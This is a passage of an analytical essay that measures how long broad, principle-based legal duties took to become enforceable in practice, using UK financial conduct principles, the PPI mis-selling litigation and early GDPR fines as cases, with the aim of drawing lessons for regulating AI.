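# How long principle-based regulation has taken to become enforceable, and whether that is fast enough for AI

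## What "enforceable in practice" means and how the delay is measured

Principle-based regulation writes the main legal duties as broad standards, such as a duty to treat customers fairly or to process personal data transparently. Regulators' guidance, enforcement decisions and court rulings supply the detail later. British financial regulators have worked with broadly stated principles since the early 1990s. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, takes the same approach, as do online safety laws in the UK and the EU and the first laws on artificial intelligence. Supporters like broad duties because they can cover conduct that nobody foresaw. But until guidance and rulings fill in a duty, firms and regulators can disagree about what it requires, and a regulator that wants to punish a breach may first have to win that argument.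 This delay matters more than usual for AI, because the systems that the duties cover can change a good deal before the argument ends.

### Rules and principles

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) compares two ways of regulating a stockbroker. Under a rule, the broker has one business day to execute any order for fewer than 10,000 securities. Under a principle, the broker must pay due regard to customers' interests "and treat them fairly". A clerk can check the one-day rule from the dates, but deciding whether the broker was fair takes judgement about the customer, the market and the order. The rule is easy to avoid, though, because a broker can bundle small orders until they reach 10,000 securities. It can also hurt customers who would get a better price if the broker spread the order over several days. The fairness principle covers both problems.

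A broad principle can also cover conduct that no rule-maker anticipated. Traders at Citigroup in London once sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and bought some of them back at lower prices. No specific rule forbade the strategy, but the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit for breaching two broad principles, one on care and one on risk management.

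Rules and principles differ largely in when their content is settled. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice between them, describes rules as law whose content lawmakers settle before people act, and standards (the usual scholarly word for principles) as law that gets its content afterwards. Rules cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. A parliament that passes a broad duty quickly has therefore left much of the work to be done later, case by case.

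A duty can therefore be legally binding before it is clear what it requires. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on regulating the most capable AI systems, gives as a sample principle that such systems "should be safe and secure". A parliament could make that sentence binding tomorrow, but except in gross cases nobody could say which developers were in breach, because under a principle the firms interpret the duty first and the regulator judges their conduct afterwards.

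A duty is enforceable in law from the day it applies, but it is enforceable in practice only once a regulator can penalise a firm that disputes the duty's meaning and expect the penalty to stand. The passage of time alone does not make a duty enforceable in practice. Black argues that certainty comes from a shared understanding of a provision among regulator, firms and tribunals, and much less from its wording.

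### The steps, and whom each one binds

Suppose a country passes a Fair Ranking Act, which requires online marketplaces to "rank sellers fairly". The largest marketplace lists its own-brand goods first and defends this by saying they arrive soonest. The Act does not settle whether that is fair.

| Step | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement: the government proposes the Act | 1 March 2010 | Nobody |
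| Adoption: parliament passes it | 1 March 2012 | The regulator, which must prepare |
| Application date: marketplaces can first breach the duty | 1 March 2014 | Every marketplace |
| First guidance | 1 May 2014 | No court and no firm |
| First investigation, of a small craft site | 1 June 2014 | The site, which must answer questions |
| First fine, on the craft site | 1 August 2014 | The craft site |
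| First contested case: a fine on the largest marketplace | 1 March 2018 | That marketplace, unless a court overturns the fine |
| Final court ruling | 1 March 2022 | The parties and lower courts, so in effect everyone |

The phrase "binding guidance" is usually misleading, because guidance is a regulator's published reading of a duty. The European Commission describes its guidelines on general-purpose AI models as "not legally binding", though it says its interpretation will guide its enforcement. *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* (2026), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, explains that the authoritative reading of the EU's AI transparency duties belongs to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Guidance is therefore a good forecast of what the regulator will do, but a firm can still dispute it. In the invented regime, the guidance of May 2014 might call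 own-brand preference unfair, and the marketplace could continue the practice and argue in court that the regulator had misread the Act. Following guidance does give a firm some protection, since courts are often reluctant to let a regulator punish conduct it had approved in print.

A code of practice has more legal weight. Under the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom, a service that takes the measures recommended in a code for a given duty counts as complying with that duty. Departing from the code is not in itself a breach, but Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant. Ofcom must also consider how far the service's alternative measures reach across the whole service. A code therefore gives near-certainty to firms that follow it, while other firms still face the uncertainties of the broad duty, with the code as an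 official benchmark for their measures.

A regulator's decision applies the duty to facts for the first time and binds the firm named in it. Other firms read it closely and often change their practices, but they can still argue that their facts differ or that the regulator got the law wrong, and a court may agree.

Only a judgment can settle the argument, and it may settle only a small part of it. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates this with a duty on landlords to provide "habitable" flats. Suppose a court finds that a flat without heating fails the test. If the next court reaches the same view on its own reasoning, the duty is as open as before. If it relies on the earlier ruling and holds that unheated flats are always uninhabitable, a rule about heating has formed inside the broad standard. Whether insects or leaking roofs make a flat uninhabitable is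 still undecided. Similarly, a ruling on the marketplace's own-brand goods would leave open whether selling the top places to the highest bidder is fair. Even a final judgment would settle nothing about fairness if it cancelled the fine because the regulator broke its own procedures.

The steps do not always come in the table's order. Under the Online Safety Act, most safety duties apply only from the day the first code on them comes into force. The EU's AI Act has no such link for its transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, which applied from 2 August 2026. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on these duties on 20 July, so firms could read the guidelines before the duties began, but the guidelines did not yet officially apply. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply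 only after formal adoption at a later date, when every language version was ready.

### Three delays

Three measures cover most of what people mean when they ask how long a regime took to become enforceable, and all of them start at the application date.

The three measures of delay all start on the application date, which is 1 March 2014 in the invented regime. The first-fine delay ends with the first penalty under the regime, on 1 August 2014, five months later. The contested-case delay ends with the first penalty on a large firm that disputes what a broad duty means, on 1 March 2018, which makes four years. The final-ruling delay ends with the court judgment that settles the disputed meaning, on 1 March 2022, which makes eight years. A minister defending the Fair Ranking Act could truthfully say that enforcement took five months, while a critic could truthfully say eight years, or twelve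 counting from the announcement. A figure for delay is therefore hard to interpret without its start and end dates.

The delays are measured from the date a duty applies because nobody can breach it before then. This leaves out work done earlier. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom had 18 months from the Act's passing to submit the first draft codes on the main safety duties to the government, with the option of one extension of up to 12 months. None of that drafting time counts towards any of the three delays. A regime that applies its duties first and drafts its guidance afterwards will therefore look slower than one that drafts its guidance first, even if both reach a settled meaning on the same day. Comparisons between regimes need the adoption date as well.

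The first-fine delay is the easiest of the three to find and the least informative. No reading of "fairly" would have excused the craft site, which published no ranking policy and ignored the regulator's letters. Its fine shows that the regulator has staff, powers and a working procedure, but it doesn't help the largest marketplace decide how to treat its own-brand goods. A small firm with a small fine also has little reason to appeal, since the lawyers would cost more than the penalty, and without an appeal no court interprets the duty. Korobkin sets out the standard economic model of litigation, in which the two sides pay for a court fight only if they predict different outcomes. Clear breaches therefore tend to end early and quietly. The disputes fought to a court ruling are mostly those in which the meaning of the duty is in real doubt, and these are the ones that show whether the broad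 duty works.

The three delays can also overstate how long firms went unaffected. A regulator may get a firm to change its conduct through a request, a restriction or a formal requirement without imposing a penalty, and a count of fines misses such supervisory interventions. Firms may also change their conduct without any prompting. *The 'Principles' Paradox* (2008), an essay by the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, argues that a firm facing unpredictable liability will tend to adopt the most conservative reading of a principle, and so behave much as if a strict rule applied. That is plausible for a cautious bank with a lot to lose in court, but less so for a marketplace that earns more from its own-brand goods than it expects to pay in fines. For firms like that marketplace, the contested-case and final-ruling delays come close to measuring the time before the duty constrains them.

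### Cases that have not finished

Averaging only finished cases introduces a further error, because it leaves out those still open. Suppose a regulator opens five cases on 1 January 2018. By 1 January 2022, one has finished after a year, another has finished after two, and three are still open after four. The regulator could in good faith publish an average of a year and a half, based on the two finished cases.

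The published average, which counts only the two closed cases, is far too low. Even if all three open cases closed on the day of the count, the average across the five would be (1 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 5, or three years. If they go on to take six, seven and nine years, the true average is five years, more than three times the published figure. Leaving out pending cases understates average durations, an error called unfinished-case bias. Statisticians face the same problem in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end of the study. They keep those patients in the data as having survived at least until then, and pending cases can be treated the same way. The researcher in 2022 cannot know the average, but can say that the middle case of the five will take at least four years.

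Counting only finished cases distorts the figures most for young regimes. Two years after its application date, a regime can have finished only cases that lasted two years or less, so those cases will look quick beside those of a regime with ten years behind it. The AI regimes are the youngest of all. When a regime has no contested case, comparisons should therefore record its delay as "at least" its present age. Leaving the regime out, or using the time to its first fine instead, would make new laws look faster than old ones only because they are new.

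### Revising in rounds

Iterative governance means issuing broad rules early and revising them, or their guidance, in rounds as evidence arrives. It is one response to the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Schuett and colleagues recommend a version of it for the most capable AI systems. Policymakers would start mostly with high-level principles, supervise developers closely, urgently build up the regulator's expertise, and probably move towards rules over time. Their stated assumptions include that developers know more than regulators about safety practices and that regulators can at least judge whether those practices are adequate. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions fail.

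*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* makes a theoretical case for this order. It models a regulator that does not know what compliance costs each firm. If the regulator waits until firms have taken their first steps, it can infer their costs from those steps and set a better requirement than it could by guessing in advance. Firms that guessed the requirement wrong must then pay to adjust, so the approach suits situations in which adjusting is cheap.

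Some existing regimes provide for rounds of revision. Ofcom must keep its published codes under review. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that the Commission plans to revise its guidelines on general-purpose AI in light of practical experience, enforcement and court rulings. Unless Ofcom and the government agree that an amendment to a code is minor, it takes at least about two months, on top of drafting and consultation. After consulting, Ofcom must submit the amendment to the government, which lays it before Parliament for 40 days, and it takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it.

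Successive rounds of codes also make the delay harder to measure. When a court considers conduct under the Online Safety Act, it must take account of the code in force at the time of the conduct. A judgment in the eighth year may therefore rest partly on a code the regulator has since replaced. How much that judgment still settles depends on whether the dispute was about the duty itself or the measures recommended for meeting it.

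## UK financial conduct principles, 1990 to 2011

British financial regulation is the longest complete case, running from the first broad duties to a court ruling on their legal effect. Black, Hopper and Band (2007), in *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, date the approach to 1990, when the Securities and Investments Board, an earlier regulator, introduced a set of principles, partly in response to firms' complaints about the cost of complying with a long and detailed rulebook. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) kept this approach when its statutory regime began on 1 December 2001. It put eleven Principles for Businesses, each a sentence or so long, above thousands of pages of rules and guidance. Principle 2 requires "due skill, care and diligence", and Principle 6 requires a firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly".

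The Principles are rules in law, and the FSA could censure or fine a firm for breaching one. Customers could not sue over a breach, because the FSA had used a power in its founding Act to rule out private claims. In the High Court judgment *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*, Ouseley (2011) accepted the FSA's explanation that it wanted to control how the Principles were interpreted and feared losing that control to private lawsuits. The banks had based their case on the exclusion of private claims.

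### Fines for breaching a principle alone

Firms wanted to know whether the FSA would punish a breach of a Principle when they had broken no detailed rule. In a 1999 letter, its chairman, Howard Davies, assured the London Investment Banking Association, a trade body, that he expected few such cases. Black and colleagues note that in practice the FSA's enforcement cases had often rested on Principles alone. Still, firms could point to the letter for about seven years, until the FSA's chief executive, John Tiner, publicly disowned the assurance on 16 June 2006. He said the FSA would bring more cases on Principles alone, as long as a firm that had thought about the question at the time could have foreseen the risk of a breach. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) reports that 30% of enforcement actions were based solely on Principles in 2006/07 and 44% in 2007/08.

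The Citigroup fine came within those seven years. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2005), the bank's traders used a spreadsheet on 2 August 2004 to send 188 sell orders in 18 seconds to MTS, an electronic bond market whose dealers had to post firm prices. The sale was about as large as a normal day's trading on the platform. Dealers' bids for the 119 bonds sold fell from about €12.4 billion to €195 million within ten minutes, and some dealers withdrew their prices for up to three days.

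The FSA found that Citigroup had breached Principle 2 by not properly considering what the trade would do to the platform, and Principle 3, on risk management, because its controls had failed. Nobody in the bank's compliance, legal or independent risk teams had reviewed the plan, and the traders had bought the equivalent of about 55,000 futures contracts when their manager had approved a position of 25,000 to 40,000. The FSA called the bank careless, but accepted that it had not been reckless or set out to disrupt the market. It made no finding of market abuse or of a breach of Principle 5, which covers market conduct.

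That left other banks unsure what was allowed. GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine* asked whether the same trade would have been acceptable if senior managers had considered it properly, but the FSA's spokesman would only repeat that Citigroup had been careless. A Citigroup executive told the magazine that the bank had broken no rules and that the problem had always been one of control. Varma, in *FSA Fine on Citigroup is total nonsense*, objected that the FSA had imposed a penalty without having to prove any serious charge. Black and colleagues argue that the FSA had in effect read a duty of care as a duty not to disrupt an orderly market, and that it might have struggled to get that standard through a public consultation if it had proposed it as a rule.

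The penalty came quickly, less than eleven months after the trade, but did little to clarify the duty. The FSA issued the final notice five days after its decision, without a tribunal hearing, so no independent body tested its reading of either Principle.

### Treating Customers Fairly

Nothing in Principle 6 explains what fairness requires of a bank or an insurer. The FSA spent more than six years filling it out, in a programme called Treating Customers Fairly, and wrote no new rules to do so. (By a quirk of drafting, "customers" in the Principle means retail customers only, so the programme hardly touched the wholesale business of the big banks.)

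Black and colleagues trace the programme's development. It was under way by June 2002, when the FSA published a progress report that gently encouraged firms to consider how they treated customers. In July 2004 the FSA analysed the life of a product from design to after-sales service and asked what fairness meant at each stage. In July 2005 it set out the steps that senior managers should take to build fairness into how their firms did business. In July 2006 it published six outcomes that firms should achieve: customers can trust that fair treatment is central to the firm's culture; firms design products for identified groups of customers and aim them at those groups; customers get clear information before, during and after a sale; any advice suits the customer; products and service live up to what firms have led customers to expect; and customers who want to switch, claim or complain meet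 no unreasonable barriers.

These outcomes are still broad, but they narrowed the argument. Regulators had traditionally looked at how firms sold products and paid little attention to how they designed them, but the second outcome made design a question of fairness. Disputes with firms narrowed the argument further. Some firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that their products suited their customers. Black reports that the FSA disagreed, because financial products are hard to judge and a customer can be happy with an unsuitable one.

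The FSA then set three deadlines, each with a harder test than the one before.

| Deadline | What a firm had to show | Share of firms that met it |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2007 | It was putting the programme into effect in a substantial part of its business | 93% of major retail firms, 87% of medium-sized retail firms, 74% of relevant wholesale firms, 41% of small firms |
| End of March 2008 | It had management information that could test whether it treated customers fairly | 13% of 96 firms with their own FSA supervisors |
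| End of December 2008 | It consistently treated customers fairly | No published figure |

The first row comes from the Financial Services Authority's *FSA announces progress made on TCF and sets further deadline* and the second from its *Treating customers fairly* (2008). The drop from 93% to 13% mostly reflects a change of test. A firm could meet the first deadline with plans, staff and processes. To meet the second, it needed data on what happened to its customers, and many firms had data only on their own procedures. Some, for example, measured how quickly they answered complaints, which reveals little about whether the answers were fair. The director in charge, Sarah Wilson, said in *FSA urges firms to meet December deadline for TCF* that the other firms were not necessarily treating customers unfairly. But more than six years after Principle 6 took effect, most of the firms the FSA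 examined could not demonstrate that they were complying with it.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) thought that about 80% of the 96 firms could still meet the December deadline. Its *FSA statement on the Treating Customers Fairly initiative* (2008), issued on 12 November, moved the programme into ordinary supervision from January and cancelled the report on the final deadline, so nobody outside the FSA found out whether the firms had met it.

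None of this material bound firms in law. The FSA described its examples of good practice as neither minimum standards nor formal guidance. It did not clarify the status of its deadlines until March 2007, the month of the first one, when it said that a firm that missed it would face closer supervision but would not, for that reason alone, be in breach of Principle 6. Firms still treated much of the material as compulsory. Test purchases by "mystery shoppers", for example, became routine, though no rule required them. Firms had some reason for caution, because in February 2007 the FSA had penalised the Nationwide Building Society partly for falling short of an FSA report on information security that was also not formal guidance.

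Black and colleagues object that the FSA was avoiding its own safeguards by elaborating a Principle through speeches, case studies and self-assessment forms. The FSA had to consult the public and weigh costs against benefits before it made a rule or issued formal guidance on one, but these informal methods let it change what it expected of an industry without doing either. It still took more than four and a half years from December 2001 to publish the six outcomes, although the usual defence of such informality is speed.

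### Payment protection insurance

While the FSA was refining the meaning of fairness, banks were selling payment protection insurance (PPI), which covers a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, illness or redundancy stops them from working. Many policies charged a single premium up front, which the lender added to the loan along with interest. A customer who repaid early might get back much less than the unused share of the premium. Some customers bought policies they could never have claimed on.

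The FSA took over the regulation of insurance sales in January 2005, and the Principles applied from the start. *History of payment protection insurance (PPI) regulation* (2017), a timeline by the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, lists a 2005 review of 45 firms that found poor selling and a 2006 review of 40 firms that found some still treating customers unfairly. In 2007 the FSA visited 150 firms, sent out 114 mystery shoppers and found serious failings. After 271 more test purchases in 2008, it was still worried about sales practices and the industry's lack of response.

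Fines did little to change this. Between 2005 and 2010 the FSA fined 24 firms a total of £13 million for failings in PPI sales, an average of about £540,000. One of them, the furniture chain Land of Leather, had let untrained staff sell the insurance. It paid £210,000 and its chief executive paid £14,000. A large bank could treat fines of that size as a small cost of selling a very profitable product.

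The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, upheld 89% of the PPI complaints it decided in the year to March 2009. Its chairman had written to the FSA on 1 July 2008 that individual complaints were the wrong way to deal with a systemic problem, because only a tiny fraction of customers with a claim to redress had complained. The FSA consulted twice and published its response on 10 August 2010, more than two years after the letter. The response set out how firms should judge complaints, including those about past sales. An open letter listed common failings in those sales and linked them to the Principles and other rules. Guidance also urged firms that discovered a recurring fault to consider compensating customers who had not complained.

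At the time of the judgment, Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) gave an estimate of £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion for what these measures would cost the banks. By August 2017 firms had paid £27 billion in PPI redress. The gap is not purely a forecasting error, because the estimate covers only the 2010 measures, while the £27 billion covers all redress since 2011. Slow enforcement doesn't explain the whole sum either, because PPI sales had grown rapidly in the 1990s, before the FSA had any power over them. But firms went on making bad sales for years after the first review, which increased the redress they eventually paid.

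### What the High Court decided

Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the British Bankers' Association, the main trade body for banks, applied in October 2010 for judicial review, a court challenge to the lawfulness of a public body's decision. Nemo Personal Finance, a lender that had sold more than 15,000 policies, supported the claim. They challenged the measures on three grounds, and Mr Justice Ouseley rejected all three on 20 April 2011.

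The banks first argued that because customers could not sue for breach of a Principle, a breach could not entitle them to compensation by another route. They cited a 1998 consultation paper in which the FSA had said that the Principles set out what it expected of firms and were not meant to create general legal rights. Ouseley held that the bar on private claims only prevented lawsuits. Parliament had told the Ombudsman to decide complaints by what was "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances", and the Principles expressed the essence of that, so an Ombudsman who ignored them would be breaking the law. Firms had to apply the same approach to complaints, because otherwise complaining to the firm before going to the Ombudsman would have little value.

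The second argument matters more for other principle-based regimes. The FSA had detailed rules on selling insurance, and the banks argued that where these rules set out what a Principle required, a firm that followed them had done enough. On refund terms, the rules required the seller to put certain information in a written summary and tell the customer that reading it was important. In its open letter, the FSA treated it as a failing if a seller who made the sale mainly by talking disclosed a relevant refund term only in the paperwork. The banks said that this indirectly added a duty to the rules. The FSA replied with examples of the gaps that the banks' reading would leave. For instance, no specific insurance rule prohibited a firm from knowingly selling a policy to somebody who could never claim on it.

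The judge sided with the FSA. He described the Principles as "the ever-present substrate to the overlay of specific rules", so a firm could follow every detailed rule and still owe a customer redress. He also thought the FSA had hardly changed its position and had mainly stated it more emphatically. The FSA had already explained in its Handbook that the detailed rules did not cover everything the Principles required.

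Finally, the banks argued that the FSA had bypassed the procedure Parliament had created for widespread mis-selling, which required approval by the Treasury and Parliament. The FSA had not used that procedure partly because it could not cover breaches of the Principles alone. Ouseley answered that it would be absurd if a regulator's powers shrank as the misconduct became more serious. The FSA's measures were guidance for firms that found systemic faults in their own sales, and he did not think they amounted to a compulsory scheme.

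The ruling settled what the Principles could do but did little to clarify what fairness required. Both sides had asked the judge not to go through the disputed failings one by one. The FSA had also conceded that a Principle could not contradict a specific rule, but the parties gave the judge no agreed example of such a contradiction to help draw the line. Firms, and then the Ombudsman, still had to decide whether a particular sale was unfair.

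The banks did not appeal. New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011) reported their decision on 12 May. In *FSA welcomes the BBA and Nemo's decision*, the Financial Services Authority told them to get on with handling complaints, of which there had been more than 1.5 million. In 2015 the FSA's successor fined Lloyds Banking Group £117 million for its handling of PPI complaints, nine times the total for all 24 firms fined over sales up to 2010.

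### Whether principles last and are hard to evade

Supporters of broad duties claim that they outlast detailed rules because they state a purpose and so cover products invented later. Black and colleagues list this as a potential benefit, along with the claim that firms find principles hard to manipulate. A firm that is unsure what a principle prohibits is less likely to look for a way around it.

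The British record supports the claim about durability. The FSA settled the wording of Principle 6 before it had any responsibility for insurance sales, and the same words later covered product design, PPI and complaint handling without amendment. The record on evasion is mixed. In their second argument in court, the banks tried to use compliance with detailed rules as a defence against a Principle, and they failed. But they had sold PPI under that Principle for six years before they lost, and for most of that time they had little need to evade it.

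Black and colleagues warned in 2007 that principles work only under certain conditions, and they listed eight. Regulators need criteria for when to use a detailed rule instead, and restraint in issuing guidance. They must allow for firms of different sizes, match supervision to enforcement, make clear how far past cases count as precedents, and not use principles to avoid consultation. Both regulators and firms need new skills. Black and colleagues thought the most important condition was a continuing dialogue that produces a shared understanding of what each principle requires. The regulation of PPI clearly did not meet that condition, since the FSA and the banks disagreed for years even about whether following the detailed rules was enough.

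By 2010 principles-based regulation had lost much of its support. After the financial crisis, critics equated it with "light touch" regulation that had trusted banks too much, and the FSA relabelled itself an "outcomes-focused" regulator. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Black accepted part of the criticism. The approach depends on trust between regulator and firm, and she thought the loss of that trust might end it as a style of supervision.

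Black also describes Treating Customers Fairly as intrusive, with compulsory reporting and checks at every stage of a product's life, and notes that it rested almost entirely on one Principle. The trusting supervision was in the part of the FSA that oversaw the financial soundness of banks. The mortgage lender Northern Rock was supposed to be under close and continuous watch there, but got remote and occasional attention. Black suggests that the FSA's problem was arguably that it was not principles-based enough, and adds that detailed rules fared no better in the crisis. The eleven Principles stayed in the Handbook, and the FSA's successor later built a more demanding broad duty, the Consumer Duty, on the same model.

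### The delays

All but the last two rows below start on 1 December 2001, when the Principles first applied under the statutory regime.

| Measure | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fine | 1 December 2001 | No later than 28 June 2005 (Citigroup) | At most 3 years 7 months |
| Six outcomes for Principle 6 | 1 December 2001 | July 2006 | Over 4½ years |
| Start of the banks' court challenge | 1 December 2001 | October 2010 | About 8 years 10 months |
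| Final ruling | 1 December 2001 | 20 April 2011 | 9 years 4½ months |
| Final ruling, for insurance sales only | January 2005 | 20 April 2011 | About 6 years 3 months |
| Final ruling, from the first principles | 1990 | 20 April 2011 | About 21 years |

Neither of the two big disputes strictly gives a contested-case delay. Citigroup paid without going to the tribunal and publicly regretted the trade. The banks that sold PPI disputed the reach of the Principles in court, but they were challenging the FSA's instructions on complaints, not a fine. The date of their challenge is the nearest substitute.

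Only about six months of the more than nine years passed between the banks' application to the court and the judgment. Most of the delay came before anyone sued, largely because firms had little incentive to. A fine of half a million pounds was hardly worth a lawsuit, and informal guidance and exhortation gave a firm little to appeal against. The banks went to court once the FSA's measures put billions of pounds at stake. If the FSA had imposed one large fine on one large bank for its PPI sales in 2006, it might have had its ruling years earlier, though it would also have risked losing because it had less evidence.

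Dating enforceability by fines and judgments leaves out supervisory work. On the FSA's figures, 93% of major retail firms were implementing Treating Customers Fairly by March 2007, a little over five years after the Principles took effect. The PPI reviews are a reason not to rely on that date, because they tested what happened to customers at the point of sale, and mystery shoppers were still finding firms that broke the rules in 2008.

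## The GDPR from proposal to first guidance and first fines, 2012 to 2020

The EU's data protection authorities published their reading of the GDPR's main duties before those duties applied, whereas the FSA took more than four and a half years to publish what fairness meant. The authorities could also impose far larger fines than the FSA, which typically fined a seller of PPI about half a million pounds. According to Computerworld's *Companies expected to face first GDPR fines this year* (2018), the maximum GDPR fine was 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever was higher.

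The slow part was passing the law, which took four years and three months. Firms and regulators then had about two more years to prepare. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2012/0011/COD*, the official record of the bill, dates the European Commission's proposal to 25 January 2012 and the European Parliament's first vote to 12 March 2014. Parliament, the Commission and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, agreed on a text in December 2015. Parliament gave its final approval on 14 April 2016, and the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 27 April. It entered into force on 24 May 2016, but nobody could breach it until it began to apply on 25 May 2018.

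### Broad duties, many of them inherited

The GDPR's duties fall mainly on "controllers", the people or organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. They must process it lawfully, fairly and transparently. Lawfulness is the most specific of these duties, because a controller needs at least one ground from a fixed list, such as the person's consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Transparency means giving people information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The regulation does not define fairness. Data protection by design requires controllers to build safeguards into a product while planning it and, by default, to use only the data they need. These duties do not specify practical details such as how many screens a phone maker's privacy notice may have.

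However, the law professor Daniel Solove notes that most of the GDPR's rules are the same as, or similar to, those of the Data Protection Directive, which the EU adopted in October 1995. Courts had been interpreting the shared terms for years. In 2017, before the GDPR applied, the EU Court of Justice confirmed a broad reading of "personal data". *The GDPR at 10* (2026), a timeline by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists the judgment among the first to refer to the new regulation.

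Some authorities could act at once because the GDPR's terms kept their meanings from earlier law. In the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, tourism webcams were streaming identifiable people on beaches and in harbours. Marit Hansen, the head of the state's authority, told IAPP in August 2018 that her legal assessment was the same before and after 25 May, but that she could now ban the processing. She had done so within three months. The authority showed the operators how to continue legally by changing the camera angle, but they stopped streaming instead.

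### Guidelines before and after the application date

Under the 1995 Directive, the national data protection authorities met as the Article 29 Working Party. It adopted its first GDPR guidelines on 13 December 2016, seventeen months before the regulation began to apply (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Article 29 Working Party Releases GDPR Implementation Guidance, Announces Privacy Shield Developments*). The guidelines covered the right to move one's data between services, data protection officers, and how to identify the authority in charge of a cross-border case. These were mostly practical matters that organisations had to arrange in advance.

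Guidance on the broad duties came later. Mondaq's *WP29 Published The Guidelines On Transparency* (2018) dates the drafts on consent and transparency to 12 December 2017, with comments open until 23 January. O'Donoghue and O'Brien (2018) reported in *Article 29 Working Party update on GDPR implementation* that the Working Party formally adopted both in April. The final transparency guidelines are dated 11 April 2018, so a firm that waited for them had just over six weeks to comply. Guidance on data protection by design did not come until 2019, when the duty was already binding.

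On 25 May 2018 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party. It consists of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. On its first day it endorsed 16 of the Working Party's guidelines, so it did not have to start again. It has since revised some of them, and its *Endorsed WP29 Guidelines* shows that new guidelines on consent replaced the Working Party's in 2020.

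The Board can issue binding decisions when national authorities disagree about a case, but its guidelines do not bind firms or courts. The Article 29 Working Party described its transparency guidelines, *WP260 rev.01* (2017), as "practical guidance and interpretative assistance". Still, the authorities that agree on the guidelines also impose the fines.

### The first fines

The date of the first GDPR fine is uncertain because sources disagree about when the Portuguese authority fined a hospital €400,000. The hospital had 296 doctors but 985 doctor accounts on its computer system, and any doctor could open any patient's file. *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement* (Oberschelp de Meneses) dates the fine to 17 July 2018. *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal* (Bairrão) places only the inspection in July, and *GDPR Case Study* (Sharma)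 puts the fine in October. The hospital questioned whether the authority had any power to fine it, because Portugal had not yet passed its own law to accompany the GDPR.

Austria issued the earliest fine with an undisputed date. *First Austrian Fine* (2018), a summary by the Austrian data protection authority, records a penalty of €5,280, including costs, on a sports betting café on 12 September 2018. The café's cameras covered the public street and car parks outside, and its signs gave customers too little warning. The authority applied the general principles of lawfulness, fairness and transparency, and the principle that controllers should collect no more data than they need.

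The café appealed and won on a point of procedure. According to the Ius Laboris account of the judgment, dated 19 August 2019, Austrian law let the authority fine a company only for the conduct or poor supervision of someone in a leading position, and the authority had never named that person. The authority had argued that it didn't need to, because EU competition fines do not require a name, but according to datenrecht.ch the court rejected the comparison. So the case over the first undisputed GDPR fine did not settle how much of a street a camera may film. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held in a German case that authorities may fine a company without identifying an individual, but that ruling came too late for the case against the café.

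Germany's first fine was more straightforward. Hackers stole the data of about 330,000 users of a social media service in July 2018, and the company reported the theft on 8 September. The data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg learned from the company's disclosures that it had stored passwords unencrypted, for use in a filter meant to stop users from sending them to strangers (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2018). The authority fined the company €20,000 on 21 November, 74 days after the report, and gave it credit for cooperating. The GDPR requires only "appropriate" security, but nobody argued that storing readable passwords met that standard.

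*Post-GDPR enforcement in Germany* (Beck and Worm, 2019) found that the highest German fine by early 2019 was €80,000, for health data exposed on the internet. *The GDPR at 10* puts the total fines that EU authorities imposed in 2018 at €458,688. The hospital's fine probably accounts for most of that.

### What regulators had predicted

Three months after the GDPR began to apply, Britain's authority told IAPP that it was too early to speculate about fines, and the French authority, the CNIL, said it did not know when it would deliver its decisions. Hansen described how a perfectly prepared complaint about a clear breach would proceed. The company would have about a month to reply, and another month if it needed a reminder. Its lawyers might ask for more time. The authority would then send a draft assessment, wait another month for comments, and write an order strong enough to survive in court.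 Six months to a first fine "would be quick", she said, and large cases would take longer.

In October, Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, predicted that the first fines would come "by the end of the year", according to The Hill's *EU data regulator says GDPR fines coming*. Austria had already fined the betting café four weeks earlier.

Hansen's six months was a good estimate for Germany, which issued its first fine 180 days after the GDPR began to apply, but Austria issued its first fine sooner. Her warning about large cases was generally right, since cases that one authority led for the whole EU often took years, but the first large case was an exception. The CNIL, which could not name a date in August, fined Google the following January. Complaints were arriving faster than authorities could decide them. ZwillGen's *Notable GDPR Enforcement Actions in the First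 Year and Key Takeaways* (2019) reports 144,376 complaints and 89,271 data breach notifications in the first year.

### The French fine on Google

Two campaign groups complained to the CNIL about Google, None Of Your Business on 25 May 2018 and La Quadrature du Net, on behalf of 10,000 people, on 28 May. They argued that Google had no valid legal ground for using people's data to personalise advertising.

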